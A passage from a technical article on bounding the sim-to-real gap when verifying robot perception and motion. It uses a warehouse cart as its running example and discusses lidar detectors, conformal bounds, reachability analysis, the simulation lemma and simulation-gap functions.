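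The main difficulty with lidar is missing and noisy points. Dark clothing reflects little laser light, and shiny film around a pallet can deflect the beam. *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift* (Huch, Scalerandi and colleagues, 2023) reports few points on the dark tyres of real racing cars. On average, a car produced 219 points in a real scan and 251 in the matching simulated one.

Some objects are missing from the simulation altogether, so a test on rendered frames can't reveal the component's errors on them. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) trained detectors for roadside lidar on digital twins, simulated copies of particular sites, that contained no walking pedestrians. The twins also differed from the real data in other ways. Their scans had about 220,000 points, compared with 50,000 in the real test scans, their objects were smaller and sparser than real ones, and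 one twin was offset from the real sensor's position. For the cart, the missing objects might be a worker kneeling behind a pallet or carrying a large sheet of cardboard.

### The gap on matched lidar scans

Many comparisons of real and simulated sensor data are hard to interpret because they use different scenes for each. Huch and colleagues cite a lidar detector that scored 87% in a driving simulator and at best 19% on real data from other streets. Nobody can tell from those figures how much of the drop came from the sensor model and how much from the change of streets.

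They avoided this problem by replaying real drives. Autonomous racing cars on an oval track in Las Vegas recorded their positions by GPS 20 times a second, and the researchers placed simulated cars at the same positions in a model of the track. This gave them a real and a simulated version of each scan. They trained two types of detector on 6,000-scan datasets, holding back a sixth of the scans for testing, and repeated each training run five times. The results below are for the better detector, PointRCNN. The score is average precision, which missed cars and false alarms both lower. A detection counts only if its box overlaps the true one by at least 70%.

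| Data used for training | Score on real scans | Score on simulated scans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real scans | 52.0% | 62.5% | 10.6 points |
| Simulated scans | 38.2% | 96.8% | 58.6 points |

Huch and colleagues report a gap of about 14 points between the two scores on real scans. This gap measures how much accuracy a team loses by training on simulated data. The cart's manufacturer needs to know how much a simulated test overstates the accuracy of one fixed detector, which the last column shows. That overstatement is more than five times as large for the detector trained in simulation as for the one trained on real data.

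*A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (2022) found the same pattern with cameras, using paired real and simulated images of traffic cones in a laboratory. A detector trained on real images performed similarly on both sets, while one trained on simulated images showed a larger difference. The gap therefore depends on the detector as well as the simulator. After retraining the detector, the manufacturer has to measure the gap again on stored frames that nobody has used to train or choose a detector.

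Averaging over all distances also hides how much the gap between simulated and real scores grows with distance. When Huch and colleagues trained and tested on real scans, the score fell from 90.4% for cars within 33 m to 16.3% for cars beyond 67 m. In simulation it fell only from 99.9% to 89.5%. Part of the decline on real scans came from label errors, because the GPS and lidar clocks were not synchronised. In one frame, the labelled box was about 0.8 m away from the car, which is four times the cart's whole tolerance.

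### Why realism scores are not enough

Scoring only the realism of the renderings, without running the detector, would be easier but could miss a badly rendered person, because a realism score usually averages over a whole image. With the camera described above, a person 10 m away covers about 0.4% of the pixels, so a renderer could get the person completely wrong and still reproduce the other 99.6% of the image perfectly.

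Huch and colleagues tested two common measures of the distance between point clouds on the original simulated scans, a version with 2 cm of random noise, and a version with 20% of the points removed. Training on the noisy version raised the score on real scans from 38.2% to 41.6%, while removing points lowered it slightly. The Chamfer distance, which is based on each point's distance to its nearest neighbour in the other cloud, ranked the version with missing points as the most realistic. The earth mover's distance ranked the three versions correctly, but its values were almost identical (17.309, 17.322 and 17.324). Even a measure that ranks simulators correctly doesn't bound the detector's error in metres.

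Chen and Negrut (2024), in *Instance Performance Difference*, compare the detector's results instead. They match individual objects, such as rocks on lunar terrain, in real and synthetic pictures and measure how similarly a perception algorithm performs on each pair. The cart's manufacturer can calculate a bound from the same kind of comparison.

### Measuring the difference for the cart

The manufacturer should first collect real frames and measure where people stood, for example with surveying equipment mounted in the aisles. The timing must also be accurate. A person walking at 2 m/s covers 0.1 m in 50 ms, so a 50 ms clock error could use up half the tolerance. If frames from one encounter are nearly identical, the manufacturer should keep only one.

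It then renders a twin of each frame, with the people, pallets and lamps in their measured positions. Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, did this for recorded drives in two Korean city districts. They matched each drive to a digital map, replaced every recorded vehicle with the model closest in size and appearance, and estimated where the lidar had been mounted on the car. They positioned each vehicle by the corner nearest the lidar, because the sensor had measured only that corner directly. Their reconstruction included cars, buses and trucks but no pedestrians, so a warehouse twin would need more work on people, who matter most.

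Lim and colleagues used the pairs to train an image generator. One detector trained on the generated images reached 93% of the score of a detector trained on real images from the same area. This is a good result for training data, but it doesn't show how much a test on rendered images would overstate a detector's accuracy.

Finally, the manufacturer runs the same network on each real frame and its twin and records the difference between the two distance estimates. If the network misses a person in only one of the two frames, the difference has no finite value, and the pair must count as a failure.

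### Adding the error bounds

The real error can't be larger than the sum of three parts:

real error ≤ simulated error + difference between the two estimates + survey error

The survey error appears because the simulated person stands at the measured position, which may be slightly wrong. Suppose the survey is always accurate to 0.02 m. The manufacturer finds a largest error of 0.11 m in 736 independent rendered frames and a largest difference of 0.07 m in 736 independent pairs. It uses each of these values as a bound and can state, with 97.5% confidence in each case, that the next frame exceeds the bound with probability at most 0.5%.

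The three parts add up to 0.20 m. The probability that at least one of the two bounds fails is at most 0.5% + 0.5% = 1%, so the detector meets its contract. Both statements hold together with at least 95% confidence. The addition is valid even if large simulated errors and large differences tend to occur in the same frames, but it requires the rendered frames and the pairs to come from the same operating distribution.

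The manufacturer already has 736 real frames with measured distances, so for this contract it should calculate the real errors directly and skip the rendering. A direct test would need only 299 independent real frames to cover 99% of further frames with 95% confidence, and it would avoid adding together worst cases that may never occur together.

The manufacturer can use the pairs to draw conclusions about frames it hasn't collected. It might render 50,000 more frames with workers in other positions and assume that the difference of 0.07 m still applies. The assumption is reasonable for small changes in position but not for a kind of reflective clothing that appears in none of the pairs. The pairs also help justify simulated deliveries, in which the detector processes frames that no real cart has recorded.

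The bound should also hold separately for each combination of distance and lighting, because an overall rate can hide poor results in a dim aisle, just as it can at a blind corner. Three distance bands and three types of lighting make nine groups. To bound the difference in all nine, with the same 0.5% failure probability and 97.5% joint confidence, the manufacturer would need 1,175 pairs per group, or 10,575 in total. The bound would then remain valid if the warehouse started running more deliveries at night, provided the frames within each group stayed similar.

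### A search-and-rescue robot in a real and a simulated arena

Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, tested two networks that recognise terrain for a rescue robot. The test set had 52 renderings and 72 photographs of the same disaster-training arena. They did not pair individual renderings with photographs, so the results compare averages.

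Accuracy can mislead when it ignores the pixels a network leaves unlabelled. One pixel-labelling network was 54.0% accurate on renderings and 98.5% accurate on photographs, but it labelled 6.0% of the pixels in the renderings and only 1.0% in the photographs. The cart's contract avoids this problem by counting a missed person as a failure.

The other network classifies small square patches, and its accuracy fell slightly, from 60.4% to 58.1%. The researchers also applied conformal prediction to it, which for a classifier returns a set of classes that should contain the right one with a chosen probability. They calibrated the standard method on renderings and also tried a weighted version that gives more influence to renderings that resemble the photographs. At targets of 80%, 90% and 95%, both methods returned all five classes for every patch. Such sets always contain the right class but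 are useless to the robot. The equivalent for the cart would be a guarantee that the distance to a person is correct to within 10 m.

The cause is the method's scoring rule, which adds up the network's probabilities from the most likely class down to the right one. This network gives almost all the probability to one class, whether or not that class is right, so the total is nearly always close to 1. In the calibration data, 87% of the scores were practically equal to 1, which made the threshold 1 too. The standard method also returned full sets for rendered test images, so the simulation-to-reality gap did not cause the problem.

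Adaptive conformal inference did better. It adjusts its target after each prediction, depending on whether the last set contained the right class. On the photographs, it achieved 95.7% coverage for the 95% target, with an average of 4.2 classes per set, and 80.6% for the 80% target, with 2.5 classes. But it needs the right answer after each prediction, which a robot in a collapsed building usually can't get.

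For the weighted method, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell renderings from photographs. It used only the average and spread of three colour channels, yet ranked a random photograph above a random rendering 99.9% of the time. If that figure is accurate, the total variation distance between the renderings and the photographs is at least 0.95. The total variation inequality would therefore be useless here, even though the patch classifier's accuracy changed by only 2.3 points.

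### From single frames to a whole delivery

Suppose a person is within 10 m of the cart for 20 seconds of each delivery. At ten frames a second, that is 200 frames, and a 1% failure rate makes two of them bad on average. If the errors were independent, about 13% of deliveries would have no bad frames. But successive frames show nearly the same scene, so their errors tend to occur together. The contract for single frames allows the share of deliveries with no bad frames to be anywhere from zero, if every delivery has exactly two, to 99%, if all the bad frames fall in 1% of deliveries.

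Adding up the failure probabilities requires no assumption about dependence between frames, but it requires a lot of data. To ensure that 99% of deliveries have no bad frames, the manufacturer would have to show that each of the 200 frames fails with probability at most 0.005%. Conformal prediction would need at least 19,999 deliveries to give a finite bound at that level.

Dependence also makes the data less informative than the same number of independent frames would be. Argüello Ron and colleagues found that the average gap between the patch classifier's confidence and its accuracy was 0.018 larger on photographs than on renderings. The 95% confidence interval for this increase was 0.005 to 0.032 when they treated patches as independent. Accounting for the similarity of patches from the same image widened the interval to −0.022 to 0.059, so the increase was no longer statistically significant.

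In a closed loop, the controller also influences which frames the detector receives. If the detector overestimates the distance to a worker, the cart drives closer and his legs disappear from the bottom of the image. A controller that brakes earlier would rarely produce such frames. Data collected with one controller therefore don't give the detector's failure rate with another. Even with the same controller, the simulated and real carts may drift into different positions and record different frames.

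### Generating the images from the state

One response is to check every image that could appear in a given position. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that the full range of real images has no established mathematical description, and that researchers use generative models as a substitute.

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) verified a network that uses runway images to steer an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s. They trained a second network to generate the images from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two numbers representing other variation, such as whether a centre-line dash was visible. They then connected this generator to the steering network. The combined network took these four numbers as input instead of an image, so existing verification tools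 could handle it.

The researchers divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and calculated the range of steering commands for each. They proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway wherever it started across the runway's width, as long as its initial heading error was fairly small. They also proved that it would come close to the centre within 16 seconds if it started within 10° of the right heading.

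These proofs cover every image that the generator can produce within the checked range, and no others. The 10,000 training images came from a flight simulator, X-Plane 11, and had only 8 by 16 pixels after processing. Katz and colleagues measured how far each training image was from the closest generated one, but this compares the generator with the flight simulator, not with a real camera. Using real photographs would not fully solve the problem, because a small difference in pixels limits the steering error only if the network's output is also known to change by a limited amount when its input changes slightly.

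### Bounding the error by region

The alternative is to ignore the images and bound the detector's error over whole runs. This error depends on where the system is and what it is doing. For example, images are more blurred at high speed. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) therefore divide the possible states into regions and, for each run, record the largest error in each region. Conformal prediction then gives one bound per region. Each run contributes only one number to a region, so it doesn't matter that successive frames are alike.

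We still have to add the failure probabilities of the regions, but there are far fewer regions than time steps. Waite and colleagues used runs of 90 steps and wanted all errors to stay within their bounds in 95% of runs. With a separate bound for each step, each bound could fail with probability at most 0.056%, compared with 0.71% when there is one bound for each of seven regions.

The method was tested on Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from a blurred image. Half of the 4,000 runs were kept for testing. The error bounds and the known equations of motion were used to calculate the range of positions and speeds the car could reach at each step. With seven regions, the largest range was 0.115, compared with 0.225 for an earlier method whose bounds varied over time.

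*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, reports a smaller advantage. When the earlier method had more data for tuning, its largest range fell to 0.177. The new method also took 256 hours of computation, compared with 48 for the earlier one. In a second test, with a model racing car that steered by lidar, the verified distance from the wall was about 21 cm with the new method and 20 cm with the earlier one.

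Both papers used only simulated sensor data, and both assume that the calibration runs come from the controller under test. Waite and colleagues leave other controllers and the move from simulation to a deployed system for future work. The method would also need much more data for the cart. To cover 99.9% of deliveries with seven regions, conformal prediction requires at least 6,999 runs, which would have to be real for the bound to describe the real detector.

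### What the planner has to assume

The planner is the part of the cart's software that chooses its route and speed. Its contract could be that if every distance estimate in a delivery is within 0.2 m of the truth, the cart keeps at least 0.5 m from people. If the manufacturer proves this for every pattern of errors within 0.2 m, the cart can come closer than 0.5 m only when the detector's error exceeds 0.2 m. A bound on the detector's failures per delivery is then also a bound on the cart's.

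The proof has to allow for the worst pattern of errors. If the manufacturer instead tested with random errors that change from frame to frame, a planner that averages ten estimates would cancel most of them and pass. On a real cart, the detector might place a worker in dark clothing 0.2 m too far away for three seconds, and averaging would not correct this error. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) inverts the contract, so that each estimate gives a set of positions where the object might be. If the cart's estimate is 1.0 m, the planner should act as though the person could be only 0.8 m away.

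The cart also has to meet the assumptions of the detector's contract. If the contract holds only below 1.5 m/s because of motion blur, the planner has to keep the cart below that speed. The planner relies on the detector and the detector's contract relies on the planner, but the argument avoids circularity by working one frame at a time. The cart starts in conditions that the contract covers. As long as the estimates have been accurate so far, the planner keeps the cart within those conditions, so the contract also covers the next frame. In their proof, Waite and colleagues similarly reason that if the system leaves the calculated range, an error must have exceeded its bound at that step or earlier.

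This planner needs every frame to be good, which a detector with a 1% failure rate per frame will seldom achieve. The manufacturer could instead design the planner to tolerate up to three bad frames in a row. The planner would keep the last four estimates, subtract from each the 0.2 m tolerance and the distance by which the cart and the person could have approached each other since, and act on the smallest result. If no more than three frames in a row are bad, at least one of the four estimates is good, so the person can't be closer than the smallest result. The cart would sometimes brake unnecessarily, because a single estimate that is far too low would stop it.

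The contract would then require the detector never to produce four bad frames in a row during a delivery, where a frame that misses a person counts as bad. Failures should be rarer under this definition, but showing that they occur in at most 0.1% of deliveries would still require about 3,000 real deliveries without a failure.

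## Bounding the error of each simulated step

Even with a perfect detector, the cart can come too close to people if it brakes or turns differently from the simulated one. Given a known state and command, the simulator's motion model predicts where the cart will be one time step later. The *one-step gap* is the error in that prediction. If the model predicts that the cart will move 100 mm in the next 0.1 s and the real cart moves 94 mm, the one-step gap is 6 mm.

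The manufacturer can measure one-step gaps in an empty hall, but must then turn a bound on single steps into a bound on whole deliveries.

### Measuring the gap on two robots

Akella and colleagues carried out the whole procedure, from measurements to hardware tests, on the Robotarium's wheeled robots and on a four-legged robot. They modeled both as a unicycle, a simple model that has a position and a heading and takes two commands, forward speed and turning rate.

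A real four-legged robot also has joints and a body that sways, so two maps translate between the robot and the model. The first takes the robot's full state and keeps only the position and heading. The second turns the model's commands into commands for the robot. On the four-legged robot, this second map is a walking controller that runs 1,000 times a second. The model advances ten times a second, so each model step covers 100 controller steps. The Robotarium's robots accept a speed and a turning rate directly, and their steps last 0.033 s.

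For each error sample, the researchers drove the robot to within 0.1 m of a random position and stopped it. They then gave it a random command and compared its actual position and heading after one model step with the predicted ones. The Robotarium robot kept following the command for 50 steps, and the four-legged robot for a full second, so that the next sample would be nearly independent of the last.

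The largest of the 600 errors on the Robotarium was 0.198, so a bound of 0.198 covers at least 99.5% of further errors drawn in the same way. The bound for the four-legged robot covers at least 97%.

The researchers added a random disturbance to every step of the unicycle model, drawn uniformly from all disturbances no larger than the bound. They tested controllers on this model in random layouts, with ten fixed and three moving obstacles for the Robotarium and five fixed ones for the four-legged robot. The robot had to avoid every obstacle for 200 steps. For each robot, they tried at least ten sets of controllers before one passed the test of 300 simulated runs. Choosing among so many candidates weakens the test's 95% confidence, but the results of 20,000 further simulated scenarios were consistent with its 99% bound. The chosen controllers succeeded in all 50 hardware runs without tuning.

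So few hardware runs can't support a claim near 99%, which means that the argument rests on the one-step errors and the simulated runs.

The bound of 0.198 is very large for a step of 0.033 s, and it combines metres and radians in one number. A Robotarium robot can drive at most 6.6 mm and turn about 0.10 radians (6°) in that time, so the bound is almost twice the largest movement the model could predict. Much of the error is probably in the heading, but a disturbance of that size could also shift the simulated robot sideways by almost 20 cm in a single step. The cart's manufacturer should bound position and heading separately.

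### From one step to a whole run

The 99.5% probability applies to one random step, but a run has 200 steps. Adding up the failure probabilities gives 200 × 0.5% = 100%, so every run could contain a step whose error exceeds the bound. If the errors were independent, the chance that all 200 stay within the bound could be as low as 0.995^200, or 37%. For the four-legged robot, whose bound holds with 97% probability, that chance could be as low as 0.2%. A step outside the bound doesn't necessarily cause a collision, but the simulated tests provide no evidence about what happens after it.

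To claim that all 200 errors stay within the bound in 95% of runs, without assuming independence, the researchers would have to show that each step's error exceeds the bound with probability at most 0.025%. They would need to measure about 12,000 errors, as many as 60 full runs contain, and find none above the bound. Testing the robot directly would take 59 successful runs to support a 95% success rate at the same confidence.

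Each of the cart's deliveries has 3,000 steps, so a 99.9% claim requires a failure probability of at most 0.000033% per step, and showing this takes about 9 million independent errors. Three thousand deliveries contain that many steps, and 3,000 clean deliveries would prove the contract directly. Collecting the errors would take far longer than making those deliveries, because neighbouring steps from one delivery are not independent. If each independent sample took 30 seconds, 9 million would take more than eight years.

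One-step data therefore don't reduce the amount of testing if the manufacturer has a single controller and needs the bound to hold at every step, but they do if it has many controllers to check. They are also safer to collect than data from near-collisions with people.

### Errors that the samples miss

The sampling procedure chooses commands at random but a controller doesn't, so errors can exceed the bound more often in operation than in the samples. Suppose 4% of the manufacturer's samples come from narrow aisles, where the cart has to turn sharply, and all the errors above the bound occur there. If the overall rate is 0.5%, then 12.5% of steps in narrow aisles exceed the bound. If the cart spends 40% of its working time in such aisles, the rate in operation is 5%, ten times the measured one.

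The samples may also leave out some kinds of movement. Akella and colleagues stopped the robot before each measured step, and their unicycle model doesn't include the robot's current speed. A loaded cart may skid when it turns at full speed, but it won't skid in the first 0.1 s after starting from rest. The manufacturer could measure steps during real deliveries instead, although the data would then apply only to the controller used for those deliveries.

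Uniform random disturbances cause a different problem, because they largely cancel out. Suppose each step of the cart can add a sideways error of up to 5 mm. If the errors are random and nothing corrects them, their total after 200 steps has a standard deviation of about 4 cm. If a worn wheel pushes the cart 5 mm to the left at every step, the total is 1 m. Both sequences satisfy the same one-step bound, but random tests would almost never include the second. Akella and colleagues prove that the real robot's next state is probably among those the enlarged model can reach, but not that the real and simulated next states have the same distribution. They conclude only that a controller that does well in the model "should likely" do well on hardware.

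### Checking the worst sequence of errors

The manufacturer can account for worn wheels by checking the controller against every sequence of errors within the bound. Reachability analysis does this by computing the set of all positions the cart could have reached at each step. If none of these sets comes within 0.5 m of a person, no sequence of errors within the bound can break the contract.

The result depends mainly on how well the controller corrects errors. Suppose the simulator and controller together multiply any difference between two paths by a factor a in each step, and the one-step gap adds at most b. The difference between the real and simulated paths after T steps is then at most

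b × (1 + a + a² + … + a^(T−1)) = b × (1 − a^T) / (1 − a)

If a is less than 1, the difference never exceeds b / (1 − a), however long the run lasts. With b = 5 mm and a controller that removes a tenth of the offset at every step, a is 0.9 and the difference stays below 50 mm. Random disturbances of up to 5 mm would rarely move the same cart more than 25 mm off its path, so a margin based on random tests would be half the size needed. If nothing corrects the offset, a is 1 and the difference can reach 1 m after 200 steps. At a = 1.01, it can reach 3.2 m in the same number of steps.

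The factor a describes the simulator and the controller, so the manufacturer can calculate it without running the real cart. The bound b has to come from data on the real cart and hold at every step.

In *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021) use measured runs to find the smallest disturbances for which the computed sets contain every measurement at every moment, a property called reachset conformance. They can also choose the controller in the same calculation, since it affects how much each error matters. In *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, Tang and Althoff (2024) extend the approach to robots that touch objects, where the motion changes abruptly at contact. Their model allows for uncertainty in both the contact and the motion. A cart needs a similar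 model when its wheels hit the edge of a loading ramp.

Sets that contain all past measurements may still fail to contain the next run. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, therefore also bound the probability that a new run falls outside the model. They count each run as one data point, so they don't need to add up the failure probabilities of its steps. But a more flexible disturbance model needs more runs, because it can fit the observed ones too closely. By the theorem behind the largest-error rule, 59 runs are enough to cover 95% of new runs at 95% confidence when a single number describes the size of the disturbances, but ten adjustable numbers require 311 runs.

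Lützow and colleagues also show which requirements carry over from the model to the real system. Suppose a cart always drifts either 5 cm to the left or 5 cm to the right, depending on which wheel is worn. A model that is correct at each moment may still allow a path that jumps from one side to the other, which no real cart would follow. Such a model is good enough for a rule like "never come within 0.5 m of a person", because each moment can be checked separately. A rule like "stop within two seconds of the warning signal" connects different moments, so the model has to reproduce whole measured paths, a property known as trace conformance. Simulation conformance is stricter still and also requires the model to match measurements of the system's internal state, such as wheel speeds.

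In tests on two simulated systems and data from an industrial robot, their models covered new runs more reliably than two simpler methods, with disturbance sets that were no larger. The probability bound assumes that new runs come from the same distribution as the measured ones. *Verified Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Tasks* (2023) shows what can happen when they don't. In its hardware experiments, a robot stayed within the sets computed from simulated data, apart from small deviations, until the researchers oiled its wheels. It then left the sets and hit an obstacle.

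### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh introduced the *simulation lemma* in 2002 for reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error. The lemma bounds how much a model's one-step errors can build up and distort its prediction of how well a policy will do. It measures these errors by comparing probabilities of the next state instead of distances in metres.

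Suppose that from every state, the total variation distance between the real and simulated distributions of the next state is at most e. Now imagine a real and a simulated run that start together. The two distributions have at least 1 − e of their probability in common, so we can match their random outcomes in such a way that both runs reach the same next state with probability at least 1 − e. The same applies at every later step, as long as the runs are still together. They therefore stay together for T steps with probability at least (1 − e)^T. The real run can fail while the simulated one succeeds only if they have separated, and so:

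real failure probability ≤ simulated failure probability + 1 − (1 − e)^T

For small e, the added term is about T × e, so it grows in proportion to the length of the run. To keep it below 0.1 percentage points over the 3,000 steps of a delivery, the manufacturer would need a simulator with e below about 0.00000033.

The error grows faster for quantities that add up over a run, such as the number of steps the cart spends within 2 m of a person. After t steps, the runs have separated with probability at most t × e. Summing this over the whole run gives an error of at most e × T × (T − 1) / 2, which grows with the square of the run's length. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the same quadratic growth for runs without a fixed end, where a discount factor makes later rewards count less.

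With e = 0.001 and 3,000 steps, the quadratic formula allows an error of about 4,500 steps, more than the whole delivery. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace this to the standard proof, which counts the same share of probability as going wrong at every step, even after all of it has gone wrong. They instead track the probability that the two systems still share. For the cart, their formula gives T − (1 − (1 − e)^T) / e, or about 2,050 steps.

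Lobel and Parr also prove that no better bound is possible under the same assumptions. In their example, one system stays in a good state forever, while the other leaves it with a small probability at each step and never returns. A real cart might similarly have a small chance at each step of losing track of its position for the rest of the delivery. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements must come from the way simulators learn rather than from a tighter analysis of the gap. Alternatively, the cart's manufacturer could show that its controller recovers from errors, which adds an assumption that Lobel and Parr's example violates.

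Because the lemma uses the total variation distance, it is useless for a small constant offset. The formula with the factor a handles such an offset easily, since an offset of 1 mm per step, for example, gives a small b. The lemma is more useful for rare but large errors, such as a wheel that occasionally slips.

Measuring e is difficult too, because it has to hold from every state. The survey describes a second version of the lemma, which uses the model's error over the data that one policy collected, plus a term for the difference between that policy and the one under evaluation. The manufacturer can therefore use data collected with this month's controller to evaluate next month's, but the bound gets weaker the more the two controllers' decisions differ.

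### Bounds that depend on the state and the command

A single error bound allows the simulated cart as much error on a slow, straight route as in a fast turn. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2024) replaces this bound with a simulation-gap function, which gives a separate bound for each state and command.

They start with a grid of states, spaced so that no possible state is further than a chosen distance from a grid point. From every grid point and with every command, they run both a mathematical model and a detailed simulator for one step and record the difference. They then fit a weighted sum of simple terms, such as the speed or its square, that is at least as large as every recorded difference. Among all such sums, they choose the one with the smallest maximum. Finally, they add a margin for the states between grid points:

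error at any state ≤ fitted function + L × largest distance to a grid point

Here L is a Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly the error and the fitted function can change between states. If the cart's error and the fitted function together change by at most 2 mm per metre along an aisle, and every position is within 0.5 m of a measured one, the margin is 1 mm. But a small patch of oil between two measured positions may make the error jump there, and the margin would then be too small.

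Sangeerth and colleagues say their bound has a 100% guarantee because it contains no failure probability. But the guarantee depends on L, which they estimate from a finite number of simulated steps. The estimate will be too low if the error changes fastest somewhere between the samples.

The method was tested on a pendulum and a TurtleBot. For the pendulum, a controller designed with the mathematical model alone let the angle leave its permitted range in the simulator. A controller designed with the gap function kept the angle within range, but only from a smaller set of starting states. The TurtleBot hit an obstacle with the first kind of controller and reached its target with the second.

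A finer grid gives a tighter bound but takes much longer to sample. When the researchers reduced the largest distance to a grid point from 0.0110 to 0.0022, the maximum of the pendulum's gap function for angular velocity fell from 0.2028 to 0.0555. A grid five times as fine has 25 times as many points for a system with two state variables, such as the pendulum, and 125 times as many for one with three. The cart's state would include at least position, heading, speed and load, so the number of points would grow even faster.

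The fitted function may also be much too large if its terms have the wrong shape. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, instead use a neural network, which can take many shapes. They tested it on a pendulum and on a simulated robot that can drive sideways. For the robot, the limit on the network's output was 0.11 m in one direction, but the margin for unsampled states and commands added about 0.2 m. Most of this margin arose because they allowed the network's output to change up to ten times as fast as its input. The total was about 0.3 m, which is as far as the robot could drive in one step.

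### Gap functions for noisy simulators

Both of these methods assume that the simulator always gives the same result for the same state and command. The controller that crashed in 44 of 1,000 noisy TurtleBot simulations came from the 2024 method. In their 2026 paper, Sangeerth and colleagues repeat each simulated step 1,000 times and bound the difference between the average result and the mathematical model. Besides a Lipschitz constant, they assume a known limit V on the variance of the results. Chebyshev's inequality then limits the chance that an average over N repetitions is wrong by more than a tolerance d:

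probability of a larger error ≤ V / (N × d²)

A controller designed with the new gap function had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same starting point. This is a clear improvement, and it supports a 95% confidence upper bound of 0.3% on the collision rate for that starting point in that simulator.

The paper also gives a guarantee of 95.95% for the TurtleBot and 93.8% for the pendulum. These figures are the confidence in the bound on the average step, not the share of runs that are safe. The researchers conclude from this bound that the expected path meets the requirement, but an average path can be safe when the individual paths are not. If half of the cart's runs hit the shelves on the left of an aisle and half hit those on the right, the average path runs safely down the middle. For the pendulum, the paper shows only the average of 1,000 runs.

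The percentages are doubtful even as statements about the average step. The proof applies Chebyshev's inequality to one state and command at a time, but the gap function is valid everywhere only if all the averages are accurate at once. The reported error probability is 0.28% for one coordinate, and summing it over the TurtleBot's 441 possible commands at a single state already gives more than 100%. The 0.28% also doesn't match the stated settings of V = 0.007, N = 1,000 and d = 0.01, for which the inequality gives 7%.

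The bound is too large for a worst-case argument. It allows position errors of about 0.11 m in each step of 0.01 s, during which the TurtleBot can drive at most 0.01 m. Errors of that size could push the robot into an obstacle faster than it could drive away, so no controller could be safe against all of them. The paper's formula and constants give about 0.02 m instead, but this is still twice the largest movement. The paper omits details of the controller design, so it's unclear how the controller met the requirement with such a large allowance.

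The TurtleBot's bound includes two tolerances of 0.01 m for uncertainty in the averages, each as large as the farthest the robot can move in one step. They would matter much less in a longer step of 0.5 s, in which the robot can drive 0.5 m. A longer step also means fewer steps in a run, but the manufacturer then has to check how close the cart comes to people between the start and end of each step.

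### The remaining gap to hardware

All three gap-function papers compare a mathematical model with a simulator (Gazebo or PyBullet). They assume that the simulator closely resembles reality, and the two later papers leave real-world measurements to future work. For the cart, a bound of 8 mm between model and simulator doesn't limit the error between the model and the real cart. If the manufacturer also shows that the simulator and the real cart differ by at most 5 mm per step, it can add the two bounds and allow for 13 mm. It could also leave out the simulator and compare the mathematical model directly with the real cart, as Akella and colleagues did with their robots.

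Measuring a full grid on hardware is rarely practical. The finest pendulum grid needs at least 26,000 states, each with 25 commands. At 30 seconds per measurement, the grid would take more than seven months of continuous work. The manufacturer could instead sort the cart's steps into a few groups by speed, load and type of turn, sample real steps at random within each group, and use the largest error measured in each group as that group's bound. Each bound would then cover most steps in its group with a stated confidence, but not every possible state.

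## Carrying a whole-run guarantee over with a margin or an allowance

A one-step bound has to hold 3,000 times in a row to cover one of the cart's deliveries. The manufacturer can avoid this by comparing whole deliveries. The *trajectory gap* is the distance between a real run and its paired simulated run, measured here as the largest difference at any moment. If the simulated cart is 0.9 m from a worker when the real one is 0.7 m from him, the trajectory gap is at least 0.2 m.

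If the manufacturer has a bound on the trajectory gap, it can add a margin by requiring a larger distance in simulation than in reality. It can add an allowance instead if it has a bound on the total variation distance, by requiring a higher probability in simulation.

### The margin theorem

Suppose the simulated cart stays at least 0.8 m from everyone with probability 99%, and the trajectory gap is at most 0.3 m with probability 95%. The real cart can come closer than 0.5 m only if the simulated cart came closer than 0.8 m or the gap was larger than 0.3 m. The first happens in at most 1% of runs and the second in at most 5%, so the real cart stays at least 0.5 m from everyone with probability at least 94%. This holds whether or not large gaps and close passes tend to occur in the same runs.

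Qin and colleagues prove the general theorem for any score that changes only a little when the path changes a little. There must be positive constants H and k such that, for any two paths,

difference in score ≤ H × (distance between the paths)^k

This condition is called Hölder continuity. If the simulated score is at least c with probability 1 − p, and the trajectory gap is at most g with probability 1 − q, then the real score is at least c − H × g^k with probability at least 1 − p − q. For the cart, the score is the robustness value, c is 0.3 m (0.8 m minus the required 0.5 m), and H and k are both 1.

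H and k are 1 for every requirement in signal temporal logic. The proof starts with single moments, where moving the cart by 0.3 m changes its distance to any fixed boundary by at most 0.3 m. "Always" takes the smallest of these distances over time, and "eventually" takes the largest. If no number in a list changes by more than 0.3, neither the smallest nor the largest can change by more than 0.3, so the same limit holds for any combination of such terms.

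The constant H depends on how the manufacturer measures the gap. If it measures the position errors of the cart and the worker separately and keeps the larger one, a gap of 0.3 m could mean that each is 0.3 m closer to the other than in simulation. H would then be 2 and the margin 0.6 m. It is better to measure the error in the worker's position relative to the cart.

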